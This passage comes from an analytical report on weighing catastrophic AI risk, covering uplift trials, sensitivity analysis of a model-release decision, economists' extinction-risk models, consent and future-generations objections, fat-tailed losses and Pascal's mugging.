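A laboratory trial then found less uplift than forecasters expected. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with language models and the internet, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. This difference could easily be due to chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that the median forecast for the group with language models had been 27%. After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of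 the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it may understate what current models can do.

The forecasters' starting estimate of 0.3% is puzzling because AI had already passed the test that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. An earlier panel of experts had also given 0.3%, but without assuming that advance. Although the two panels had different members and slightly different questions, the mismatch is a reason not to treat the 1.5% estimate as a measurement of how much the capability raises the risk. The same caution applies to the estimated effect of the mitigations.

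Surveys about AI risk in general are less useful for choosing a mitigation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that 272 researchers put the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities will cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 12% with efforts to reduce the risk and above 20% without them. The gap suggests that mitigation is valuable, but it doesn't show which measures to fund.

### Sensitivity analysis

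A sensitivity analysis changes the assumptions behind a result to see whether the choice changes. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising its own proposals, tells analysts to do this for the preferred option and to report switching values, the values at which that option would stop being worthwhile. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) includes a project with an initial cost of £2 million and a net value of £582,000. If its equipment costs rise by 40%, the net value is still £432,000. The switching value for the initial cost is £2.58 million.

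In the release example, the developer can calculate how much each assumption would have to change before limited release had a higher expected value than release with safeguards. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | Value used | Limited release better if |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of high uplift | 20% | above 54.5% |
| Benefit of release with safeguards | 340 | below 226 |
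| Benefit of limited release | 150 | above 264 |
| Harm despite safeguards, high uplift | 440 | above 1,010 |
| All harm figures, high uplift | as in the table | over 2.7 times as large |

The fourth row deserves the most suspicion because developers may overrate their own safeguards. Harm of 1,010 would mean that the safeguards stopped about half of the harm instead of four-fifths. HM Treasury tells analysts to correct for such optimism at the outset, based on errors in past forecasts. The last row matters to the insurer who thought the harm from open release should be 10,000 instead of 2,000. If all the high-uplift harm figures were five times as large, release with safeguards would be worth −108 and limited release 50.

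Testing one assumption at a time can make a choice look safer than it is. Safeguards would still be best if only the chance of high uplift changed, to 40%, or if only the high-uplift harm figures changed, all becoming 50% larger. But if both changed, limited release would be worth 90 and safeguards 70.

### Common errors

An expected value of 244 looks more precise than the guesses it is based on. If the chance of high uplift could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, the developer should report that safeguards are worth between about 160 and 310.

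Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a range of this kind for epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. If future AI could coach such people in both laboratory work and planning, and nobody added mitigations, the central estimate would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 around the higher figure. Quoting only the 14,000 would hide most of the uncertainty and understate the average, because a 5% chance of more than 305,000 deaths adds over 15,000 to the average by itself. Even a range this wide can settle a decision, since a mitigation that would be worth its cost at the low end would be worth it anywhere in the range.

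Leaving out benefits biases the comparison towards caution, because withholding would always look best if the release table listed only harms. Some benefits are hard to price, such as what independent researchers learn by studying a model they can download. HM Treasury suggests asking how large an unpriced benefit would have to be to change the result. At a 20% chance of high uplift, the benefits missing from the open-release row would have to be worth $284 million more than those missing from the safeguards row to change the result. The developer can then look for evidence on whether a difference that large is plausible.

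Totals can also hide who bears the harm. Release with safeguards might save time for millions of programmers while patients at a few poorly defended hospitals suffer most of the damage. HM Treasury's guidance allows analysts to give more weight to effects on poorer people. The weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. If the victims' median income were half the national figure, each dollar of harm to them would count as about $2.46. If all the harm fell on this group and the benefits kept a weight of one, release with safeguards would be worth 104 and limited release 101, reducing the lead from 114 to 3. HM Treasury requires analysts to show the weighted and unweighted results together. Neither result accounts for whether the patients agreed to the risk or whether anyone will compensate them.

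## Weighing extinction risk in cost-benefit analysis

An analyst has to give deaths a dollar value to enter them in a table like the one for the release example. Economists have used the same method to weigh the possibility that AI kills everyone, and their answers are far apart. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculated what share of its income a country should spend on reducing the risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) found that faster economic growth is worth a risk of at most 0.28% under their preferred assumptions. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) found that longer lives are worth a risk of up to 97% in the simplest case. All of them maximise expected value or expected utility, so the gap comes from what they put into the calculation.

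### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying that together prevent one death on average. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Because this figure comes from what people pay to reduce small risks, it doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

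American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million or more. If attacks on hospitals killed 40 people in the release example, those deaths would add $400 million to the harm at $10 million each.

At the same rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). People could still pay it over a decade or two. But the same multiplication gives unrealistic values for large risks, since avoiding a 50% risk would be worth $5 million, which few people will ever have. Jones deals with this by assuming that each further dollar of lost consumption hurts more than the one before.

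### How much to spend

Jones takes it as given that AI will be developed and that it brings a single risk of extinction after a period of some years. During that period, society can give up consumption to reduce the risk. It should keep doing so until the last dollar costs as much in lost enjoyment as it adds in expected future life. If *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation, the condition is

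*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

The left side is the ratio of mitigation spending to consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when mitigation spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

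Jones then works out a fuller model. In its baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% and the other inputs over wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. A government has to choose one budget without knowing which run describes the real world, and the best budget under that uncertainty need not equal the 8.1% average.

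The 15.8% is also hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate it. Spending that share for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 per person if income equals consumption, as the model assumes. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy seems to come from the units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, so it overvalues life by a factor of ten.

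With matching units, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, and it stays at zero until the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the median answer to one question in the survey by Grace and colleagues, the best level is about 8% of GDP a year. The simulations have the same unit mismatch, so the share of runs with no spending should be well above a third. The 1.8% from the simple condition becomes 0.18% a year if the spending is spread over ten years.

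Jones's broader conclusion, that society spends too little, may still hold. Even 0.18% of American GDP is about $50 billion a year. That is about a thousand times what the world spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, according to an estimate of around $50 million cited by Growiec and Prettner, though spending has grown since then.

The conclusion depends on effectiveness, though, whose value Jones assumes because nobody has measured it. An effectiveness of 0.01 means doubling the spending would reduce a 1% risk to about 0.993%. In the fuller model, the first $290 billion or so (1% of annual US GDP) would remove only 0.7% of the removable risk. If a few billion dollars could pay for some effective measures, this model would not show it.

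### How much risk to accept for faster growth

In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depended heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced deaths from other causes.

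Growiec and Prettner compare two futures. In the first, people keep control of the important decisions, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI never threatens human survival. In the second, AI takes over those decisions. Everyone dies immediately with probability *p*. Otherwise, the AI serves human interests and consumption grows by 30% a year. If *W*₀ is the total discounted utility of the first future and *W*ₐ is that of the second when it goes well, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − *p*)*W*ₐ is greater than *W*₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

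*p* = 1 − *W*₀/*W*ₐ.

The utility of consumption is

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where *C* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive. The number θ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. When θ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and utility can grow without limit. When θ is 1.5, utility can never exceed 2, however rich people become. These are the results with a discount rate of 3% a year:

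| θ | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most studies of individual risk aversion find values above 1. At that value, the limit is so low because present consumption already provides about 99.5% of the highest possible utility. Decades of 30% growth can add only the remaining 0.5%, while extinction would eliminate all utility. Even 40% growth would raise the limit only to 0.30%.

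But the 99.5% figure is doubtful. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive, which would mean an American could live on little more than a dollar a year. If people consumed 100 times the minimum, the limit would be about 6%.

The value of a statistical life provides another check on the calibration. At $10 million, 40 years of life are worth 180 years of consumption, or about 4.5 years of consumption per year of life. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption. With the 4.5-year value and θ still at 1.5, the highest acceptable risk would be about 20%. The 0.28% figure therefore depends as much on the assumed minimum as on risk aversion.

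They also calculate what people would pay to remove the risk. With θ at 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Consumption growing at 30% a year would make up this loss in about seven years, which makes the sacrifice less drastic. The 87.5% figure assumes that paying is certain to remove the risk, while Jones's calculation allows for the possibility that the money achieves little, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

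### Counting years of life

Bostrom counts the years that people alive today can expect to live, and assumes that they have about 40 left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might find ways to reverse ageing. If everyone's yearly risk of death then stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*. Launching it increases life expectancy if

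(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

A patient can also postpone surgery in the hope of a better surgeon. Bostrom's next model therefore lets the risk fall each year as safety research advances, while people continue to die of other causes. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

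or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here *p*₀ is the risk if the launch happens today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 50%, the results are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
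| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

In the second row, the risk after 8.8 years is 32%. Another year of research would cut it by 1.6 percentage points, raising the chance of survival from 68% to just under 70%, a relative increase of about 2.3%. But about 2.5% of the population would die during that year, so further delay is no longer worthwhile. Waiting loses more lives than it saves if research progresses very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it progresses very quickly.

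The death rate in this model is too high for the near future. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people alive today are young enough to live for decades, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model assumes. With realistic death rates, the best delay in the second row would be longer than 8.8 years.

Bostrom also suggests that safety research may progress fastest just after developers have a complete system, because they can then test the system and use it to help with the research. In many versions of his model, it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly organised pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work into secret military programmes or by becoming permanent.

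### How 0.28% and 97% can both be right

Each limit follows correctly from its assumptions, which differ in almost every respect.

| | Growiec and Prettner | Bostrom's simple model |
|---|---|---|
| What AI adds | Consumption | Years of life |
| Value of having more | Falls quickly, with a ceiling | Each year counts equally |
| Future without AI takeover or superintelligence | Humanity survives and gets richer | Everyone now alive dies, after 40 years on average |
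| Whose lives count | Humanity's, indefinitely | Those of people alive today |
| Discount rate | 3% a year | None |
| Highest acceptable risk | 0.28% | 97% |

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each contributes. If Bostrom's simple model discounted future years at 3%, the 40 years would be worth 1/(1/40 + 0.03), or 18.2 years, and the 1,400 years 1/(1/1,400 + 0.03), or 32.6 years. The limit would fall from 97% to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%, because most of the extra years are so far away that each adds little value after discounting.

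The size of the gain matters even more. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, without discounting and about 15% with it.

Counting each extra year for less than the last makes little difference to the limit if the decline is gradual. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, and without discounting the limit is still 93%. No study can observe how people value their thousandth year, so extending the curve that far is guesswork. A ceiling on utility, like the one in Growiec and Prettner's function, could lower the limit much further.

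The decision also depends on what happens without a launch. In Bostrom's model, everyone alive then dies fairly soon, whereas in Growiec and Prettner's first future, individual deaths don't count because utility depends on the consumption of a humanity that never dies out. Someone who expects ordinary medicine to extend lives has less reason to take the gamble. If remaining life expectancy would reach 200 years without superintelligence, Bostrom's limit on acceptable extinction risk would be 86%.

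Discounting sometimes favours taking the risk. With Growiec and Prettner's preferred values, the fast-growth future is worth having even if human extinction is certain, as long as extinction comes at least 196 years after the AI takes over. At a discount rate of 3% a year, utility that far ahead counts for about 0.3% as much as utility today. Someone who thinks the lives of people in the 2220s matter as much as lives today will reject that conclusion and should also reject the discount rate that produced it.

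Better forecasts may not settle the disagreement either. Taken at face value, the 2022 tournament's two median forecasts of extinction caused by AI, 0.38% and 3%, are both above 0.28% and far below 97%. Two people who agreed on either forecast could still disagree about whether to build the technology.

### Killing, consent and what people want

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can also be read as the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. His simple model therefore assigns the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies as to a plan that would certainly kill 97% of people and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have children.

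One reply is that the simple model only calculates life expectancy. Bostrom adds other considerations in later models and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. This is a fair description, but it means that 97% is not a limit on acceptable risk. Another reply is that deliberately killing people is worse than developing a technology that might kill them, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Many people believe this, but the model doesn't account for it, so a decision-maker who accepts it has to add moral rules to the calculation.

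In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, though he counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his views about AI. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

The comparison with surgery strengthens this objection, because surgeons need their patients' permission, and launching superintelligence would be like operating on eight billion people whose interests conflict. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with five years left would gain life expectancy at any extinction risk below 80%, while a person with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below 22%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and points out that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier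 launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose.

A defender of an early launch could reply that the people who die during a delay did not consent to it. That is a reason to ask them too, but it doesn't give a developer the right to choose for everybody.

Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He expects that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. This is his guess, not a survey result, and people might change their minds after thinking about it. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Anyone who still wants to act on the model has to claim to know people's interests better than those people do, which Haggstrom calls paternalism.

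### Future generations

Haggstrom's other main complaint is that Bostrom counts only people alive now, despite his years of influential work on the importance of future generations. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the wider question for later work. Haggstrom replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if policymakers might act on it.

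The restriction has a large effect. Suppose that the world's population stays the same size and that humanity would last equally long with or without superintelligence. Longer lives then mean fewer births, so the total number of years lived does not change. Someone who counts all those years equally would see no benefit in life extension itself and would accept no extinction risk for it. If superintelligence also made each year twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would be 50%. It would be higher still if superintelligence protected humanity from other disasters.

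Binder (2021) found a similar difference between private and shared interests in an earlier model of the same choice, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending large amounts on safety, even if future generations count for nothing. For example, a programme that reduced the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each. A government can explain this to voters without asking them to accept a theory about the distant future.

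The argument still requires evidence that the programme would reduce the risk by that much. It also justifies spending only up to a limit. A further measure that costs more than $10 million per expected life saved fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, though someone who counts future generations might still support it. In Jones's model, giving weight to a future population the size of today's raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, although the problem with units affects both figures.

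Some philosophers go much further and argue that reducing extinction risk is overwhelmingly important because the future could contain an enormous number of people. David Thorstad criticises how they calculate this value in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Preventing extinction this century does not prevent it in the next. If the risk stays high, humanity probably won't survive long enough for those people to exist.

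A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose each century that humanity survives has a value of *v*, and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth four centuries, and removing all the risk from this century alone raises that to five. If *r* is 1%, doing the same raises it from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so removing this century's risk is no more valuable when the risk is higher.

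Defenders of the larger estimates can reply that the danger may be temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but only 0.1% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect 1,000 centuries of value, counting this one. Reducing this century's risk from 20% to 19% is therefore worth ten centuries, compared with one-twentieth of a century if the risk stays at 20% in every later century. Bostrom's hope that superintelligence would protect people from other threats is one reason to expect such a fall. But that is a prediction about hundreds of centuries, and the estimated value of reducing the risk is 200 times larger if the prediction is right. Shulman and Thornley's argument doesn't depend on it, because they count only the lives of people alive today.

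## Handling tiny probabilities and unbounded losses

Multiplying a very small probability by an enormous loss can give almost any answer, because nobody knows either number well. This problem affects estimates of losses in the far future, as well as estimates of ordinary financial losses when a few extreme events cause most of the damage.

### When extremes set the average

Most cyberattacks cost fairly little and a few cost a great deal. Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution. If the smallest harm is $1 million, the chance that an attack does more than *x* million dollars of harm is

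P(*X* > *x*) = *x*^(−α).

The tail exponent α determines how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger. The mean harm is α/(α − 1) million dollars if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

| Tail exponent | Chance of more than $10m | Chance of more than $1bn | Mean harm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 1 in 32,000 | $3m |
| 1.1 | 7.9% | 1 in 2,000 | $11m |
| 1.0 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | Infinite |

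When the exponent is 1.1, half of the mean comes from attacks that do more than $1 billion of harm. Records of 200 attacks probably include none that large. Estimating the exponent doesn't help much, because with 20 records the standard error is about 0.3, which is too large to tell 1.5 from 1.1 reliably. Telling 1.1 from 1.0 takes about 500 records.

Real losses can't be infinite, but if we limit them, the mean depends heavily on the limit we choose. With an exponent of 0.5, the mean is $62 million if no attack can do more than $1 billion of harm, and $20 billion if the limit is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output.

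In the release example, suppose the analyst assumed an exponent of 1.5 but the true value is 1.1. Every harm figure should then be 3.7 times as large. At a 20% chance of high uplift, release with safeguards would be worth −12 and limited release 77. The developer would therefore have chosen the wrong option because of an error that could easily go unnoticed with only 20 records.

Economists call a tail "fat" if the probability of extreme events falls more slowly than exponentially. The normal distribution has thin tails, with only 0.13% of events more than three standard deviations above the mean (Conte and Kelly, 2021). In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for global warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C, but the chance of warming above 20°C is 0.0045% under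 the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7% under the fat-tailed one, nearly 400 times as high. Pindyck knows of no data that could show which distribution is correct.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails can break cost-benefit analysis altogether. His "dismal theorem" has four steps:

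1. People are risk-averse. In a common formula, the value of an extra dollar is *C*^(−η), where *C* is consumption as a share of today's and η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much when consumption has halved and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to 1%. This value has no ceiling as consumption approaches zero.
2. Write future consumption as e^(−*y*) times today's, so that *y* measures the loss. If *y* follows a normal distribution and people know its spread, extreme losses are so improbable that the expected value of an extra future dollar is finite.
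3. In practice people must estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and it may be larger than they think. Allowing for this makes the tail fat. The probability of a large loss now falls only as fast as *y*^(−*m*), where *m* increases with the number of observations and the strength of prior knowledge.
4. Meanwhile, the value of an extra dollar rises as e^(η*y*), which eventually outgrows any fall of the form *y*^(−*m*). Adding up the products over all possible losses gives infinity.

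Taken literally, this means society should give up nearly everything it has now to secure a little more consumption in a possible disaster. Pindyck puts the implied willingness to pay for cutting greenhouse gas emissions at close to 100% of GDP.

More data delays this problem but doesn't remove it. If η is 2, the product of value and probability starts rising when *y* reaches *m*/2. If *m* is 4, this happens when consumption falls to 14% of today's level, which is a conceivable disaster. If *m* is 20, it happens when consumption falls to 0.005%, or about $2.50 a year for the average American, which is too little to live on. Weitzman thinks people know much more about asteroids, from their orbits and past collisions, than about extreme warming. He lists "runaway computer systems" among the few other dangers whose worst cases might be comparable, though his intuition is that climate change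 is more critical.

Weitzman makes the result finite, rather than proposing to spend everything, by setting a level of consumption below which people die. He ties that level to λ, something like the value of a statistical life but for a whole civilisation, measured in years of consumption per person. If η is 2 and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5%, removing the risk is worth a share of consumption equal to 0.005λ/(1 + 0.005λ). Nobody knows the right λ for a civilisation. The share is 33% if λ is 100, Weitzman's rough figure for an individual life, 83% if it is 1,000, and 98% if it is 10,000.

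*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) rejects the formula in the first step. Suppose deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, a society should pay this even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000, but no society would.

Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail isn't enough to produce an infinite result. If consumption has a Pareto tail with exponent *k*, the result is infinite only if η is greater than *k* + 1. Nordhaus estimated *k* from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for economic disasters in general and 2.4 for the very worst, so even for the worst, η would have to be above 3.4, and Weitzman considers a value of 2 plausible. This evidence is reassuring about wars and slumps, but the most extreme observations all come from Liberia's collapse, and a country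 that collapses alone can still receive food and aid from the rest of the world.

Pindyck argues that an extra dollar is worth a great deal to a starving person, but not an infinite amount. If that value has a ceiling, willingness to pay is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. In Pindyck's example, this happens if the value stops rising before consumption has fallen by about 90%. Pindyck adds that the money to avoid different catastrophes comes from the same budget. If society would pay 10% of GDP to avoid each of twelve catastrophes, considered separately, it would need 120% of GDP to avoid them all.

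These replies deal with the infinity, but Weitzman had already argued that the answer would then depend on where people put the ceiling. Nordhaus suggests a way to test how much this matters. An engineer deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings can plan for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance a year, then repeat the calculation for 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the safe distance settles at around 100 metres, rarer earthquakes make no difference. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the answer depends on the extremes and the calculation can't settle the question. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concluded that no universal rule determines when to use cost-benefit analysis.

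### Pascal's mugging

In 2009 Bostrom described a problem called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to use magic powers to do an enormous amount of good in return. If the victim thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that this is true, and the stranger promises to save a quadrillion lives, handing over the wallet saves 1,000 lives on average. Finding bigger promises less believable helps the victim only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and the stranger can easily add more zeros to the promise.

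*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why simply ignoring such offers is harder than it looks. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 99.9%. This trade seems good, and so does each later one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

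Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for comparing gambles must accept one of three things:

- Recklessness: for any certain good, however great, and any chance, however tiny, some prize is large enough to make the chance better.
- Timidity: at some point a tiny fall in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large.
- Non-transitivity: the theory breaks the transitivity axiom, so every one of the devil's trades can be an improvement even though the last ticket is worse than the first.

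*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defends a view close to recklessness. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research with a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the donor should save the person, but doubts that intuitions about tiny probabilities are reliable. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. He also thinks the alternatives to his view are worse. For example, people who reject it may have to find out what happened in ancient Egypt before deciding how to help people today.

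Recklessness also has strange results. Consider a gamble with a one-half chance of 2 units of value, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so a reckless person who won any of its prizes would want to exchange the prize for another ticket. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good.

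### Three remedies and what they cost

**Bounding utility.** If the value of outcomes has a ceiling, there is a limit to how much value the stranger can offer. The drawback is extreme caution near the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. An alternative gives 10^80 years on heads but adds one second of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is already close to the ceiling, the first gamble is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years. A ceiling also leads to Wilkinson's Egyptian problem. If enough good things happened long ago, the world may already be near the ceiling, and helping people now would add almost no value.

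Losses would also have to be bounded, which Beckstead and Thomas find even less plausible because further years of suffering don't seem to matter less as they add up.

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested **ignoring chances below a cut-off**. But an analyst could then ignore a flood by dividing it into a million slightly different floods, each below the cut-off. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by starting from the most extreme outcomes and ignoring them only if their combined probability is below the cut-off. Even then, with a cut-off of 0.001%, a 0.0009% chance of saving 10^80 lives could never be better than a 0.0011% chance of saving one. And if the cut-off is one in a million, 10,000 companies could each ignore a separate one-in-two-million risk of the same disaster, although the total chance is 0.5%.

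**Weighting risk.** Under Buchak's risk-weighted utility, a cautious person who squares the probability of a gain treats a one-in-a-million chance as one in a trillion, but the stranger can offset this by promising a million times more. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that this theory avoids recklessness only if utility also has a ceiling. The same person gives small chances of loss more weight, treating a one-in-a-million chance of disaster as about two in a million.

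The philosopher Christian Tarsney prefers a middle position in which a rational person may have gaps in their preferences and need not be either fanatical or anti-fanatical, according to a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. This avoids the worst results on both sides but gives little help to someone who has to decide.

### The particle collider

Courts have faced a real case of this kind, over the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Before it started up, a few critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. An earlier fear about accelerators involved strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge Richard Posner wrote that the low and often unknown probability of such dangers is "among the things that baffle efforts at responding rationally to them".

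Suppose the collider's discoveries are worth $5 billion. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, so the experiment would fail a cost-benefit test if the chance of disaster were above 1 in 16 million. Physicists had arguments that the chance was far lower, but an argument can be wrong. If one such argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 when it does, that possibility alone adds a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster, which is enough to fail the test. Nobody can measure either of those figures. Someone who favours the experiment could also claim a 1 in 16 million chance that its discoveries will one day prevent extinction. That would double the benefits to $10 billion, and nobody can measure that chance either.

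*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) is about the difficulty facing a judge asked to stop the Large Hadron Collider because of a tiny chance that it will create a dangerous black hole. Every expert has a personal stake, either in a physics career or in their own survival. No lawsuit had reached a ruling on the merits, and a federal court in Hawaii had dismissed one for lack of jurisdiction. Johnson suggests that judges examine how the safety case could have gone wrong, through defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity or bias. A judge can investigate those questions without choosing a probability between one in a million and one in a trillion.

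### Whether AI risk is such a case

Published estimates of extinction from AI are much higher than this. The median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues was 5%, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 60,000 times the collider's threshold. The estimates may be badly wrong, but a person who believes them can take the risk seriously without an unusual theory of tiny probabilities.

The difficulty returns when one actor asks how much its own choice changes the risk. In the release example, release with safeguards is worth $114 million more than limited release. With eight billion lives valued at $10 million each, adding more than 1.4 in a billion to the chance of extinction would cancel that lead, and no test can measure a difference that small. Adding one in a million would create an expected loss of $80 billion, which would outweigh everything else in the table.

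People who compare this to a mugging can point out that the developer's choice will almost certainly not affect whether humanity survives. It is also unclear whether wider access would raise or lower the risk. It might help an attacker start a catastrophe or help a defender prevent one, and an analyst could defend a probability of one in a billion for either.

But tiny individual effects can add up to a large one. Suppose the work of 10,000 people would lower the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%. On average, each person would lower the risk by one in a million, which is 8,000 lives in expectation. If they all dismiss that as too small to count and don't do the work, the risk stays at 5%. One more person might add more or less than this average, or nothing.

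The repaired cut-off rule also treats the two cases differently. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, it would exclude the collider's black hole but not extinction from AI at a total probability of 5%, so a small change in that 5% would still count in full. The rule could exclude the change only by disregarding small *differences* in probability, which would also entitle all 10,000 people to stay at home.

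The comparison with Pascal's mugging is fairer when the calculation relies on enormous future populations. If 10^20 future lives are at stake, a change of one in 10^18 in the probability of losing them is equivalent to 100 lives in expectation, and almost any action could plausibly have an effect that small. The comparison is less fair for arguments like Shulman and Thornley's, which count only people alive today.

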